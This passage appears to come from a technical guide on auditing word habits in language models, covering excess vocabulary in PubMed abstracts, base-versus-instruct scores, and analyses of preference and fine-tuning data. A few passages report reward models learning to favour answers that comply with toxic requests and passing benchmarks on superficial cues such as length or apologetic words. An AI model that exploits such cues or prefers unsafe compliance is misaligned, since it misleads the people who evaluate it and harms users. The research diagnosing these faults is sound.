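Such answers are hard to find. Outside the training industry, few people write long, polite replies with headings to strangers' questions. Contractors do, but they follow style instructions, and a model trained on similar instructions will share the resulting habits, so the comparison will miss them. Forum posts are plentiful, but they are so short and bad-tempered that almost any assistant will look wordy and polite beside them. A third option is to give the model the start of a document written by a person and compare its ending with the real one. This matches subject and register closely, but it tests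 continuations instead of chat.

General human text is much easier to get, and it is useful for finding out what kind of writing a dataset contains. The usual mistake is to treat the differences as faults. A collection of instructions will contain more imperatives than the BNC, but so would a cookbook written by a person. Human-written medical reviews would look suspiciously formulaic next to human-written film reviews, judging by the sentence templates that Shaib and colleagues counted in both.

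### Earlier text projected forward

Another approach is to compare present-day writing with a forecast made from older writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number one would expect from previous years. They used 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and worked out the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. The preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the rule for the forecast, which for 2024 is:

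expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × max(share in 2022 − share in 2021, 0)

The forecast for 2024 assumes that a word that was already rising keeps rising at the same yearly pace for two more years, and that a word that was falling stays at its 2022 level. It doesn't use data from 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected them. If a word occurred in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022, the forecast for 2024 is 1.6%. If the actual share is 2.4%, the excess is 0.8 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Comparing 2024 directly with 2022 would give a ratio of 2.

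By this measure, "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as expected, and "potential" occurred in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. That year 454 words exceeded Kobak and colleagues' threshold for excess, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the Covid pandemic. The size of a rise is a poor guide to its cause, since "Zika" rose even more than "delves", to 40 times its expected share in 2017. The type of word is a better guide, because the excess words of the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were almost all style words, two thirds of them verbs. Kobak and colleagues sorted the words by hand without knowing which year each came from.

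They also used the excess to estimate the minimum share of abstracts that had passed through a language model. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, then at least 5.2% of abstracts went through a model, assuming the forecast is right and models caused the rise. Combining words raises the minimum. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common ones gave 13.4%, so they settled on 13.5%.

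The method detects a change in word use but does not identify its cause. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that use of "mash" in PubMed abstracts rose tenfold, though ChatGPT is not known to overuse the word. To screen out such cases, the study had ChatGPT write versions of real abstracts and kept only the words that ChatGPT also used more than the human authors did. Publishers can also create false trends when they start adding copyright lines or citation notes to their abstracts. Kobak and colleagues wrote more than 100 search patterns to delete such additions and found them in about 270,000 abstracts. They also cannot distinguish an author who used a model from one who picked up its vocabulary, though they expect such borrowing to be much rarer and slower.

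Excess vocabulary is indirect evidence about training data because it reflects the words authors left in after editing. A word that every author deleted would not show up, however often the model used it.

### Why recent text is a contaminated reference

If at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 passed through a language model, that year's abstracts are no longer a purely human reference. Using the papers themselves instead does not avoid the problem. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), the rate of 20 AI-favoured words rose from 0.240% in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025 in preprint abstracts, and from 0.110% to 0.254% in the papers themselves, which is nearly the same proportional increase.

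The language of news has changed less, but the change appears in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini complete human news sentences from 2020 and 2021, then picked out the 20 content words the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, use of those words in real news rose in 26 of the 34 languages and fell in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Use of comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally, fell by an average of 4.5%.

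The damage to a measurement depends on the measure. Let c be the share of model-written text in the reference, h the true human rate of a word and m the model's rate. Then

measured reference rate = (1 − c) × h + c × m

If a model uses a word 25 times as often as people do, and 13.5% of the reference corpus is model-written, the word's rate in the reference is 4.2 times the human rate, and the measured ratio falls from 25 to 5.9. No word can show a ratio above 1/c, where c is the model-written share of the reference, so the limit here is 7.4. The measured difference in rates is (1 − c) × (m − h), where m and h are the model and human rates, so it shrinks by only 13.5%. Contamination therefore does the most harm to ratios, especially for the words the model overuses most, which are the ones an investigator most wants to find. This calculation assumes that the model-written text in the reference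 uses the word as often as the target corpus does, which won't hold if that text comes from a different model or if people have edited it.

The simplest remedy is to use reference text from before November 2022. Words for newer events and products will then look over-represented, and someone has to set those aside.

### Whose English is the human baseline

Early reference corpora still differ in whose English they represent. The BNC is British, while PubMed abstracts come from all over the world, many by authors writing in a second language, and journals may have edited them. An assistant's users might not recognise either as normal English.

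Cleaning a contaminated reference can also skew it towards native English. Kobak and colleagues' minimum estimate of model use was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers in the second group may use models more, or native speakers may be better at spotting and removing words that suggest model use. In either case, filtering out recent abstracts that contain those words will remove a larger share of East Asian writing than British. A comparison with the remaining "human" text would then pick up differences between varieties of English as well as between people and models.

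It is unclear how much the variety of English in the reference corpus matters. In a 2011 study summarised by Pojanapunya and Watson Todd, Goh compared Sherlock Holmes stories with reference corpora that differed in size, genre, period and variety of English (British or American). Genre and period significantly changed the number of keywords. But Goh only counted the keywords, and switching from British to American English could change which words are on a list without changing its length. It seems sensible to split a human baseline by country or first language where the data allow, and check whether a supposed model habit still appears in comparison with each part.

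### Rejected answers and other models' output

In preference data, the rejected answers can serve as the reference corpus. They respond to the same prompts as the chosen answers, so comparing the two shows what the labels favour. Habits common to both sides, like the use of "crucial" in the toy dataset, cancel out, so the comparison misses them. Where different models wrote the two sides, as in the unjudged Olmo 3 pairs, the comparison measures how the models differ rather than what a judge preferred.

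Developers can find what is peculiar to a model by comparing its output with that of other models or an earlier version of the same model. OpenAI's figure for "goblin" comes from this kind of comparison. It also misses faults that all assistants share, especially where models have been trained on synthetic text from one another.

### Base models, and two scores that use them

A base model is a useful reference for telling whether a habit arose before or after the model's training as an assistant. The Florida State University group whose windowed measure of prevalence was described earlier built two scores that use this reference. The group had a base model and an instruct model from each of six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi) continue the 42,000 abstracts, 4,200 from each year from 2012 to 2021.

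The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS), from Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, is a plain difference:

LAS = prevalence in model text − prevalence in human text

A positive score means that the model overuses the word. The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS), which the same three researchers present in both papers, brings in the base model:

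TPS = min(instruct − human, instruct − base) − max(0, base − human)

The first term is positive only if the instruct model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The second term subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. Four hypothetical words illustrate the score. Prevalence is the percentage of windows that contain the word, and scores are in percentage points.

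| Human | Base | Instruct | LAS of instruct model | Rise after the base stage | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3% | 1% | 5% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 4 | 0 | −4 |

In the top row people and the base model agree, and all of the overuse arises later, so the score is 4 points. In the row below it, use rises by 2 points after the base stage and the score is nevertheless 0. The formula shows why. When the base model lies between people and the instruct model, it reduces to

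TPS = (instruct − base) − (base − human)

so the base model's overuse counts against the word twice, once by shrinking the later rise and once as a penalty. This makes a high score a cautious sign that something happened after the base stage. A score of zero is ambiguous, because later training may have left the word alone or may have added to an existing habit. Reporting the plain rise from base to instruct alongside the TPS removes the ambiguity.

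In the real data, "suggest" is the clearest case of overuse inherited from the base models. Averaged over the six families, the instruct models used it in 9.3 percentage points more windows than people did, but the base models already exceeded people by 9.6 points. The word ranks third by LAS and is absent from the top 20 by TPS. By contrast, nearly all the overuse of "furthermore" appeared after the base stage, with an LAS of 7.7 points and a TPS of 7.5. "Highlight" and "crucial" also stay in the top 20 by TPS.

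Small differences between the two lists mean little. Within one model the TPS can never exceed the LAS, yet for "to" the published average TPS is 13.0 points and the average LAS is 12.3. Juzek and colleagues report negative shifts as zero, which would explain this if one model family doesn't overuse the word.

Juzek and colleagues also score whole texts, using the root mean square of the LAS values of all the words in a text. On this measure, instruct models are closer to human text than their base models in five of the six families. When the measure is restricted to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the advantage shrinks in two families and reverses in the other four. So training as an assistant seems to bring a model's overall use of words closer to people's while moving its use of content words further away. A text's score is only meaningful in comparison with other texts' scores,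 because a word like "these" adds to the score whoever writes it. On a further 8,400 abstracts, the human text scored 0.0304.

With the TPS, Ming and colleagues instead divide the score of the instruct text by that of the base text. The ratio is 1.73 for Falcon, 1.42 for OLMo, 1.41 for Gemma and 1.19 for Llama. Ratios above 1 are almost guaranteed, because a word has a positive TPS only if the instruct model uses it more than the base model does. The differences between families are more informative, and suggest that some developers' training changes vocabulary much more than others'.

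Ming and colleagues also used etymologies from Wiktionary to compare the shares of content words with Romance origins (French or Latin, such as "enhance") and Germanic origins. In most families, the instruct model used relatively more Romance words than the base model. Llama was the exception overall. The Romance share rose among its nouns and among its adverbs, but nouns and adverbs made up less of the instruct model's text, and this outweighed the rise within each class. English speakers have long associated French and Latin words with formality, so Ming and colleagues tentatively suggest a shift towards a "language of prestige". Because the reference is the base model, the result doesn't establish that assistants use more Romance words than scientists do.

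### What a base-model comparison can't settle

Despite its name, the "preference shift" score reflects everything that happens between the base and the instruct model, including supervised fine-tuning. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate fine-tuning from preference learning. Separating them requires a model saved between the two stages, or experiments on feedback itself, which are the subject of *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

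Base models are also not a neutral starting point. Those released since 2023 were probably trained on a good deal of assistant-written text from the web, so a habit that spread from earlier assistants would look like part of ordinary language learning, and the TPS would subtract it. Juzek and colleagues think it very likely that the models were trained on some of these abstracts, which could make the base models' continuations closer to human writing than they would be on new text.

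Another possible problem is that part of the TPS measures which section of an abstract a model writes, which would not carry over to chat. The base models' most overused items include "result", "than", "significantly" and the number 10, which belong to the reporting of findings. The instruct models' include "these", "finding", "suggest", "further", "research" and "could", which belong to a closing paragraph about what the findings mean. The models are given only the first half of an abstract, without the results, so base models may make up numbers while instruct models skip ahead to the implications.

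### Why "to" and "this" come first

Both scores are differences in percentage points, so they favour common words. If "to" went from 60% of windows to 72%, it would gain 12 points while becoming only a fifth more common. Juzek and colleagues concede that their scores are probably less sensitive to rare words with large relative increases, and suggest using log ratios to find them.

Juzek's study of 34 languages ranks words by such a ratio, which gives a different order than ranking by difference. In 100,000 English news continuations, "additionally" appeared in none of the human windows and 421 of the model's, while "emphasize" appeared in 16 and 5,180. "Emphasize" has the much larger difference, 5.2 percentage points to 0.4, but "additionally" has the larger ratio after smoothing, 843 to 314. That lead is fragile, because a single human window containing "additionally" would have reduced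 its ratio to 281 and put "emphasize" first. The study ranks a word only if the model used it at least 20 times, but it sets no minimum for human uses.

### How generating and cleaning the text affect the result

When a model generates the target or reference corpus for a study, the decoding method affects what is measured. These three studies all used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. This makes the output reproducible, but it also turns slight preferences into absolute ones. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence a base model gives "important" a 40% chance and "crucial" 35%, and that later training swaps the two figures. Under greedy decoding, "crucial" would go from never appearing to always appearing. With ordinary random sampling, a user would see it go from 35% to 40%. Greedy output can therefore show which words have changed rank, but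 it is a poor guide to how often users will see them.

Greedy decoding also tends to make models repeat themselves, so in the experiment on abstracts, no sequence of four tokens could occur twice in a continuation. Human authors did not have this restriction. A model could use a four-token drug name only once, and would then have to write something like "this treatment", which could inflate the counts of the determiners at the top of the lists. Base models probably run into the rule more often because they repeat themselves more, and if so, the rule would distort the TPS as well as the LAS. The 120-token minimum would also have made models that finished early pad their endings.

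Cleaning adds another model to the process. Ming and colleagues name GPT-4o-mini as the cleaner and Juzek and colleagues name GPT-4.1-mini, but both are instruct models of the general kind being studied. Even with the same instructions for every text, the cleaner surely had more to delete from the models' continuations than from the human ones. The published checks did not vary decoding or cleaning, so rerunning the analysis with random sampling, no ban on repeats and only fixed cleaning rules would be a valuable test of the rankings.

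### Matching the reference to the question

One reference corpus is rarely enough to answer a question, because each leaves an alternative explanation possible. The last column of this guide gives a second comparison that helps rule out that explanation.

| Question | Main reference | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a word more than people do in the same situation? | Human answers to the same prompts, from before November 2022 | One half of the human answers against the other, to measure ordinary variation |
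| What kind of writing does the dataset contain? | A large general corpus | Human text from a few specific registers |
| Has published language changed since chatbots appeared? | Earlier text projected forward | Model-written versions of the same texts, to screen out cases like "mash" |
| Did the habit arise after the base stage? | The base model from the same family | Human text, to see whether training moved the model towards people or away |
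| Do the labels favour the word? | Rejected answers to the same prompts | Only the pairs in which one model wrote both answers |
| Is the habit peculiar to this model? | Other models' answers to the same prompts | Human answers, to reveal habits that all the models share |

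## Finding which features win in preference pairs

Comparing all the chosen answers in a dataset with all the rejected ones gives a rough idea of which features are preferred, but it ignores the fact that each label records a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Comparing the answers within each pair shows how often they differ in a given feature, and how often the answer with more of that feature was chosen.

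### What a label can record

Movva and colleagues have a term for each of these. Let f(A) be the amount of some feature in answer A, such as the number of emoji, or simply 1 if the answer contains "crucial" and 0 if it doesn't. For a pair of answers A and B, the difference is

d = f(A) − f(B)

A feature is a measurable preference if d, the difference in that feature between the two answers, regularly differs from zero. It is an expressed preference if d helps predict which answer won. Measurability depends only on the answers, so a developer can check it before paying for labels. Neither term describes what labelers want, since labelers can't express a dislike of a word that both answers contain.

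In the toy dataset, "crucial" is the hard case. For each subject, it occurs in 30 of the 50 chosen answers and 30 of the 50 rejected ones, but very different sets of pairs can produce these totals. If both answers contain the word for 30 prompts and neither does for the other 20, then d is zero in every pair and the labels hold no information about the word. If both answers contain it for only 10 prompts and just one answer does for the other 40, then the answer with the word wins 20 of those 40 pairs. Across both subjects, that is an even split in 80 pairs, which is some evidence that labelers are indifferent to the word, although it is still compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 39% to 61%.

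Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen answers, so a model that starts out using "crucial" in 5% of its answers will move towards the chosen answers' rate of 60%, whatever the rejected answers contain. DPO compares the chosen and rejected answers, so when a word is equally common in both, the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it largely cancel. They don't cancel exactly, because the word follows different sentences in the two answers.

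This argument is based on how the two methods work, not on an experiment. If it holds, a developer who audits only the labels will find nothing wrong with "crucial", and will then teach the model to use the word by fine-tuning it on the chosen answers.

### Testing a feature named in advance

The simplest test for a suspected word is to take the pairs in which only one answer contains it and count how often that answer wins. A commenter on the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* did this for two strings in HH-RLHF. The string "https://" occurs only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the other answer in 940, so answers with a link won 17% of the time. For "I don't know" the counts are 165 and 230, a win rate of 42%. If the phrase made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand datasets.

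A count like this can't separate a feature from whatever tends to accompany it. Logistic regression can, at least for accompanying features that someone has thought to measure. The usual one is length:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × d + γ × ℓ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here ℓ is the number of words in A minus the number in B. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score that depends only on the feature and the length. The constant α accounts for any tendency to pick the answer shown first. Movva and colleagues randomized the positions, so α should be near zero in their data.

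They also rescale d and ℓ to have a standard deviation of 1, which makes coefficients comparable across features. A rise of one standard deviation in d then multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β. (The paper has "log-odds" here by mistake.) In Community Alignment, β for writing in paragraphs instead of lists is −0.37, averaged over annotators. Since e^−0.37 is 0.69, a rise of one standard deviation in d cuts A's odds of winning by 31%. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, A's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 41%.

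The regression has to include length because length alone can make a word look preferred. Suppose again that a word occurs at random once per thousand words, so it appears in 18% of 200-word answers and 33% of 400-word ones. Suppose also that every pair has one answer of each length, that the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and that labelers have no opinion about the word. When only one answer has the word, that answer is the longer one 69% of the time, so the answer with the word wins 54% of these pairs. In a large dataset, this would be highly significant. With ℓ in the regression, β would be about zero.

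Controlling for length can also hide part of a real preference. Headings and worked examples make an answer longer, and if people like them partly for the added detail, the control removes some of that effect. Movva and colleagues treat the control as optional and report that, without it, features resembling length show up as preferences. Running the regression with and without the control shows how much of a feature's effect depends on length.

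Adding named features can improve a reward model's predictions even when the model already reads the whole text. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar in meaning it is to the prompt. Ten text-only models had AUCs below 0.74, and the best model with the extra inputs reached 0.84. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gain is surprisingly large, because a language model should be able to recognise a refusal unaided. Perhaps the models struggled because training adjusted only a small part of each one. Oprea and Bâra also found that each feature had a weak effect alone and that combinations mattered more. A regression on one feature at a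 time would miss such combinations, for example if annotators preferred refusals only when the request was harmful.

### Finding features that nobody has named

Naming features in advance limits an audit to what its author already suspects. The method of Movva and colleagues, WIMHF (after the paper's title, *What's In My Human Feedback?*), instead derives a list of features from the pairs themselves. It begins by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracting one embedding from the other:

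e = embedding of A − embedding of B

The subtraction removes most of what the two answers share. The result is still unreadable, since no single number in it stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder makes it more readable. This is a small network that compresses e into 32 numbers, sets most of them to zero, and then tries to rebuild e from the rest:

z = the encoder's output for e, keeping on average the 4 largest values of 32

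rebuilt e = decoder × z

Training makes the rebuilt version as close to the original as possible. With only about four numbers for each pair, the network does best if each of the 32 features stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs. The values are signed, so if a feature corresponds to emoji use, a positive value means A has more emoji, a negative value means B has more, and zero means no notable difference. Training also requires the first eight features to rebuild e reasonably well by themselves, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features.

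To name each of the 32 features, the language model GPT-5 looks at five pairs with very high values on that feature and describes in a phrase what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times, each time with a different sample of pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then checks each description on 300 other pairs by marking whether it fits A better (+1), B better (−1) or neither (0). The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is called the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and keep the feature only if that correlation is significant after a Bonferroni correction. Finally, they run the regression with the length control separately for each remaining feature.

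The method's weakest point is fidelity, or how well each description matches its feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass the fidelity test, compared with only 4.9 when principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, replaces the autoencoder. But the average correlation is only 0.33, and with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A description such as "uses informal language" is therefore only a rough guide to what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading examples across the whole range of a feature's values.

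The features capture a good part of what the labels depend on. Predicting the labels from the features gives an average AUC of 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The improvement over guessing is on average 67% of the reward model's. A language model also compared the features active in 5,000 Community Alignment pairs with the reasons the annotators had written. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason 60.4% of the time. Four inactive features chosen at random matched 33.3% of the time, which suggests that many descriptions are general enough to match almost any reason. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the predictive features, and by their median ratings all were clear and 41 were helpful.

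### What wins in each dataset

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, pairs of Reddit comments with their upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data of the open recipe Tülu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and concentrated on the first five datasets. The effects in the table are in percentage points, with length held constant. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a percentage of the reward model's improvement over guessing, calculated from the published AUCs.

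| Dataset | Wins more often | Wins less often | Share of reward model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusals (−31) | 93% |
| PRISM | Substantive information about abortion (+11), neutral tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion (−14), asserting one as definitive (−8) | 77% |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps instead of advice on mindset (+17) | Paragraphs instead of bullets (−48), stress on sustainability (−34) | 70% |
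| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10), slang and informality (+7) | none in the main results | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14), going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) | 30% |

The +19 for Markdown is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more Markdown minus A's chance when B has more. Because the positions are random, the answer with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of the time, not 69%. By the same calculation, a refusal on LMArena still wins about a third of the time.

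The last column shows how well each row describes its dataset. On LMArena, 32 features explain nearly everything that a reward model can predict. On HH-RLHF, they explain less than a third of it, so the list is missing most of what determines those labels.

Each autoencoder learns its own features, so the rows aren't directly comparable. GPT-5-mini therefore judged the same 12 broad features in 10,000 pairs from each of the five datasets. Direct answers and structured formatting help in almost every dataset. The effects of most other features vary, and LMArena and Reddit often show the opposite preference from HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. An informal tone with jokes and emoji helps an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurts it in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, it has the largest negative effect of all 12 features. Dwelling on harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit but hurts in Community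 Alignment.

Developers often train on several of these datasets at once. If informal answers win in half the pairs and lose to the same degree in the other half, a regression on the combined data will show no preference. A reward model trained on the mixture might also learn nothing about informality, or, if it can recognise Reddit questions from the prompts, it could learn to score slang higher in answers to Reddit-style questions and lower elsewhere. Running the regression on each dataset separately before mixing them would at least reveal the conflict.

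Annotators within one dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues let β vary by annotator. For using paragraphs instead of lists, β has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, nearly twice that of any other feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A single reward model trained on these labels would learn to score lists higher and would serve that minority badly.

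### Changing the labels to test a finding

Movva and colleagues also tested how changing labels based on a feature affects a reward model. On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect marks pairs in which one answer correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. The researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the most extreme values of this feature, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures whether a reward model scores the best of several answers highest.

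With the original labels, the reward model picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 label swaps it scored 46.2%, and its scores on the other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error. This is better evidence than any of the regressions because only the labels changed. It shows that a few labels, which the feature had correctly flagged, caused much of the reward model's failure. But the corrected model still gets more than half the safety questions wrong, and nobody trained an assistant with it.

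Swapping labels might also work for a verbal habit like "arguably", which wins 12 of its 16 contests in the toy dataset. Swapping the labels in four of the pairs it won would leave it with 8 wins. But each swap also reverses every other difference between the two answers, and in some of those pairs the better answer presumably won. Swapping is easier to justify for unsafe answers, where the label itself was wrong. For "crucial", the labels contain nothing to correct, so a developer would have to edit or replace the answers.

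### Searching for patterns that a computer can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns that a short line of code can detect exactly, such as "the answer has more than 300 words", whereas an embedding feature has only an approximate description. A language model looks at small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with its code. A second model checks whether the code matches the description and sends it back for correction if not. After merging duplicates, the program runs every pattern on the whole sample and tests whether it is associated with a particular label, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false positives. A pattern must then pass again on examples held out from the first test.

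For each surviving pattern, a language model then rewrites examples to remove it while keeping their meaning, and Ravuru and Srivastava measure how far this changes the predictions of a classifier trained on the data. They ran this causal test on classifiers for ordinary text, not on reward models. Their main case was MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 MNLI examples and narrowed them to ten. One was a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86. Rewriting the sentence without the negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average.

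Of two classifiers trained on the same MNLI data, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no confirmed effect on either model, but only 27 rewrites were usable, so the test could easily have missed an effect. On IMDB film reviews, none of the eight patterns tested had a significant effect, although words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with the labels. A word can therefore predict the label in a dataset without a model having learned to rely on it.

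For preference data, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search and the statistical test but did no rewrites. Their data came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, so the patterns they found show how a reward model could pass the benchmark for superficial reasons, but not what any assistant has learned.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
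| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | "In summary," | rejected | 4.9 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Factuality | "known", "renowned", "famous" or "notable" | rejected | 1.6 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 |

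Several rows cover exact words and phrases, which an audit of verbal habits needs. But the test doesn't control for length. Long answers lose in the Focus part, and "In summary," may lose only because long answers tend to contain it. The Harry Potter row reflects the benchmark's questions more than anyone's taste, and Ravuru and Srivastava call it topic-specific noise. Large odds ratios can also seem more useful than they are. Of the Focus answers with more than 300 words, 82% were rejected. But a score of 25% for guessing implies three wrong answers for each right one, so if the analysis included all of them, the overall rejection rate was already 75%.

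In a sixth part of the benchmark, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this part may contain no superficial signal, or only signals that such code can't express. The search will also miss any word that the proposing model doesn't suggest.

### Correlation, topic and authorship

A winning feature, such as "arguably" in the toy dataset, may not be the reason an answer won. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn the feature, because training uses whatever predicts the label. The regression is therefore more useful as a warning about what a model might learn than as a description of what people like. Testing whether people like "arguably" would require showing them two versions of an answer that differ only in that word.

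Topic confounds pairs less than whole corpora, since both answers respond to the same prompt. It can still hide a preference. If answers with emoji won 70% of comparisons about recipes and 30% about tax advice, with equally many comparisons in each, their overall win rate would be 50%. Movva and colleagues' features describe only the answers. Adding the prompts, along with terms for how prompts and answers interact, raised the average AUC of embedding-based predictions only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain was larger for HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674, so what wins there seems to depend more on the prompt. The simplest remedy is to run the regression separately for each broad topic.

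A more serious confounder is the model that wrote the answer. On LMArena the two answers come from different models, and Movva and colleagues control for length but not for authorship. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 65% of the time purely on content, and uses Markdown in 80% of its answers while the weak one uses it in 40%. Among pairs where only one answer has Markdown, the strong model wrote that answer 86% of the time. The Markdown answer would then win 61% of these pairs even if voters didn't care about Markdown, an apparent effect of +21 points, compared with the published +19. Most real pairs are probably less lopsided, but the LMArena figure alone doesn't show that voters like Markdown.

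Community Alignment provides a check, because one model wrote all its answers. Paragraphs instead of bullets lowered an answer's chances there by 48 points, so annotators' liking for structured formatting can't be a by-product of differences between models. No such check exists for refusals, since the answers in Community Alignment rarely differ in that way. Where a dataset records which model wrote each answer, an investigator can add authorship to the equation:

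P(A wins) = σ(α + β × d + γ × ℓ + strength of A's model − strength of B's model)

The regression estimates the models' strengths along with the other coefficients. β then reflects how strongly the feature is associated with winning after adjusting for the general quality of the two models. This doesn't help if one model always uses the feature and the other never does, as could happen with some words in the unjudged Olmo 3 pairs, where the large model wrote every chosen answer.

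### Why single words are hard to find

WIMHF was built to find broad differences, and it is likely to miss a habit of using one particular word. Replacing "important" with "crucial" barely changes what an answer means, so it should barely change the embedding. The autoencoder uses its 32 features to capture whatever accounts for most of the variation between answers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but links in HH-RLHF illustrate the difficulty. They win only 17% of their contests, a far stronger effect than any in the table of datasets, but those contests make up less than 1% of roughly 160,000 pairs. A feature for links would barely help the autoencoder reconstruct the other 99%.

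Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described features for Community Alignment from 24 to 72. Movva and colleagues kept 32 because average prediction accuracy didn't improve with more, but an auditor who wants to find narrow habits might reasonably choose 128.

For words, it seems better to skip embeddings and run the pairwise test on every lemma in the vocabulary, with the length control and a correction for multiple testing. This approach is limited by the amount of data. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability, at the 1% significance threshold, takes about 1,200 pairs in which only one answer has the word. If the word appears in 1% of answers, independently on the two sides, that requires about 59,000 pairs in total, or about 170,000 with a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 lemmas. If it appears in 0.1% of answers, which is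 still fairly frequent for a word like "delve", even the uncorrected test requires nearly 600,000 pairs. Most preference datasets are smaller than that, so finding no expressed preference for a rare word is weak evidence that labelers were indifferent to it.

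## Skew in fine-tuning examples, and tracing habits back to them

Fine-tuning examples have no rejected answers or labels, so an investigator can't calculate which features are preferred. They can still find which words the answers overuse, which parts of the data those words come from, and what kinds of prompt they follow. When a developer has published the data, as with the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, an investigator can also start with an odd habit of the finished assistant and trace it back to the examples behind it.

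### Testing examples that have no rejected answer

Overall rates reveal habits that appear throughout the dataset, such as the use of "crucial" in the toy example, but they can miss a habit confined to a small part of it.

Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from many smaller datasets, so another test is to compare each component with the rest. Tülu 3's mix has about 940,000 examples, including separate datasets for mathematics, coding and pushing back against users. A phrase with an unremarkable overall rate may come almost entirely from one dataset. The comparison also picks up differences in subject, since a mathematics dataset will over-represent "equation", so it is better for finding which dataset a suspicious phrase comes from than for deciding whether a phrase is suspicious.

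Neither test finds a prompt-linked skew like that of the emoji in the toy dataset. Finding one requires comparing answers to prompts that have some feature with answers to prompts that lack it. To search many combinations of features at once, investigators can score each one by its normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[P(both) / (P(prompt feature) × P(answer feature))] / −ln P(both)

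The score is 0 if the two features are independent, 1 if each occurs only with the other, and −1 if they never occur together. In the toy data, half the prompts are about cooking, 20% of the answers have emoji, and 20% of the examples have both, so the score is ln(0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2)) / −ln 0.2, or 0.43. "Crucial" scores 0 because it is equally common in both subjects. The measure needs a minimum count, since two features that each occur once, in the same example, score 1.

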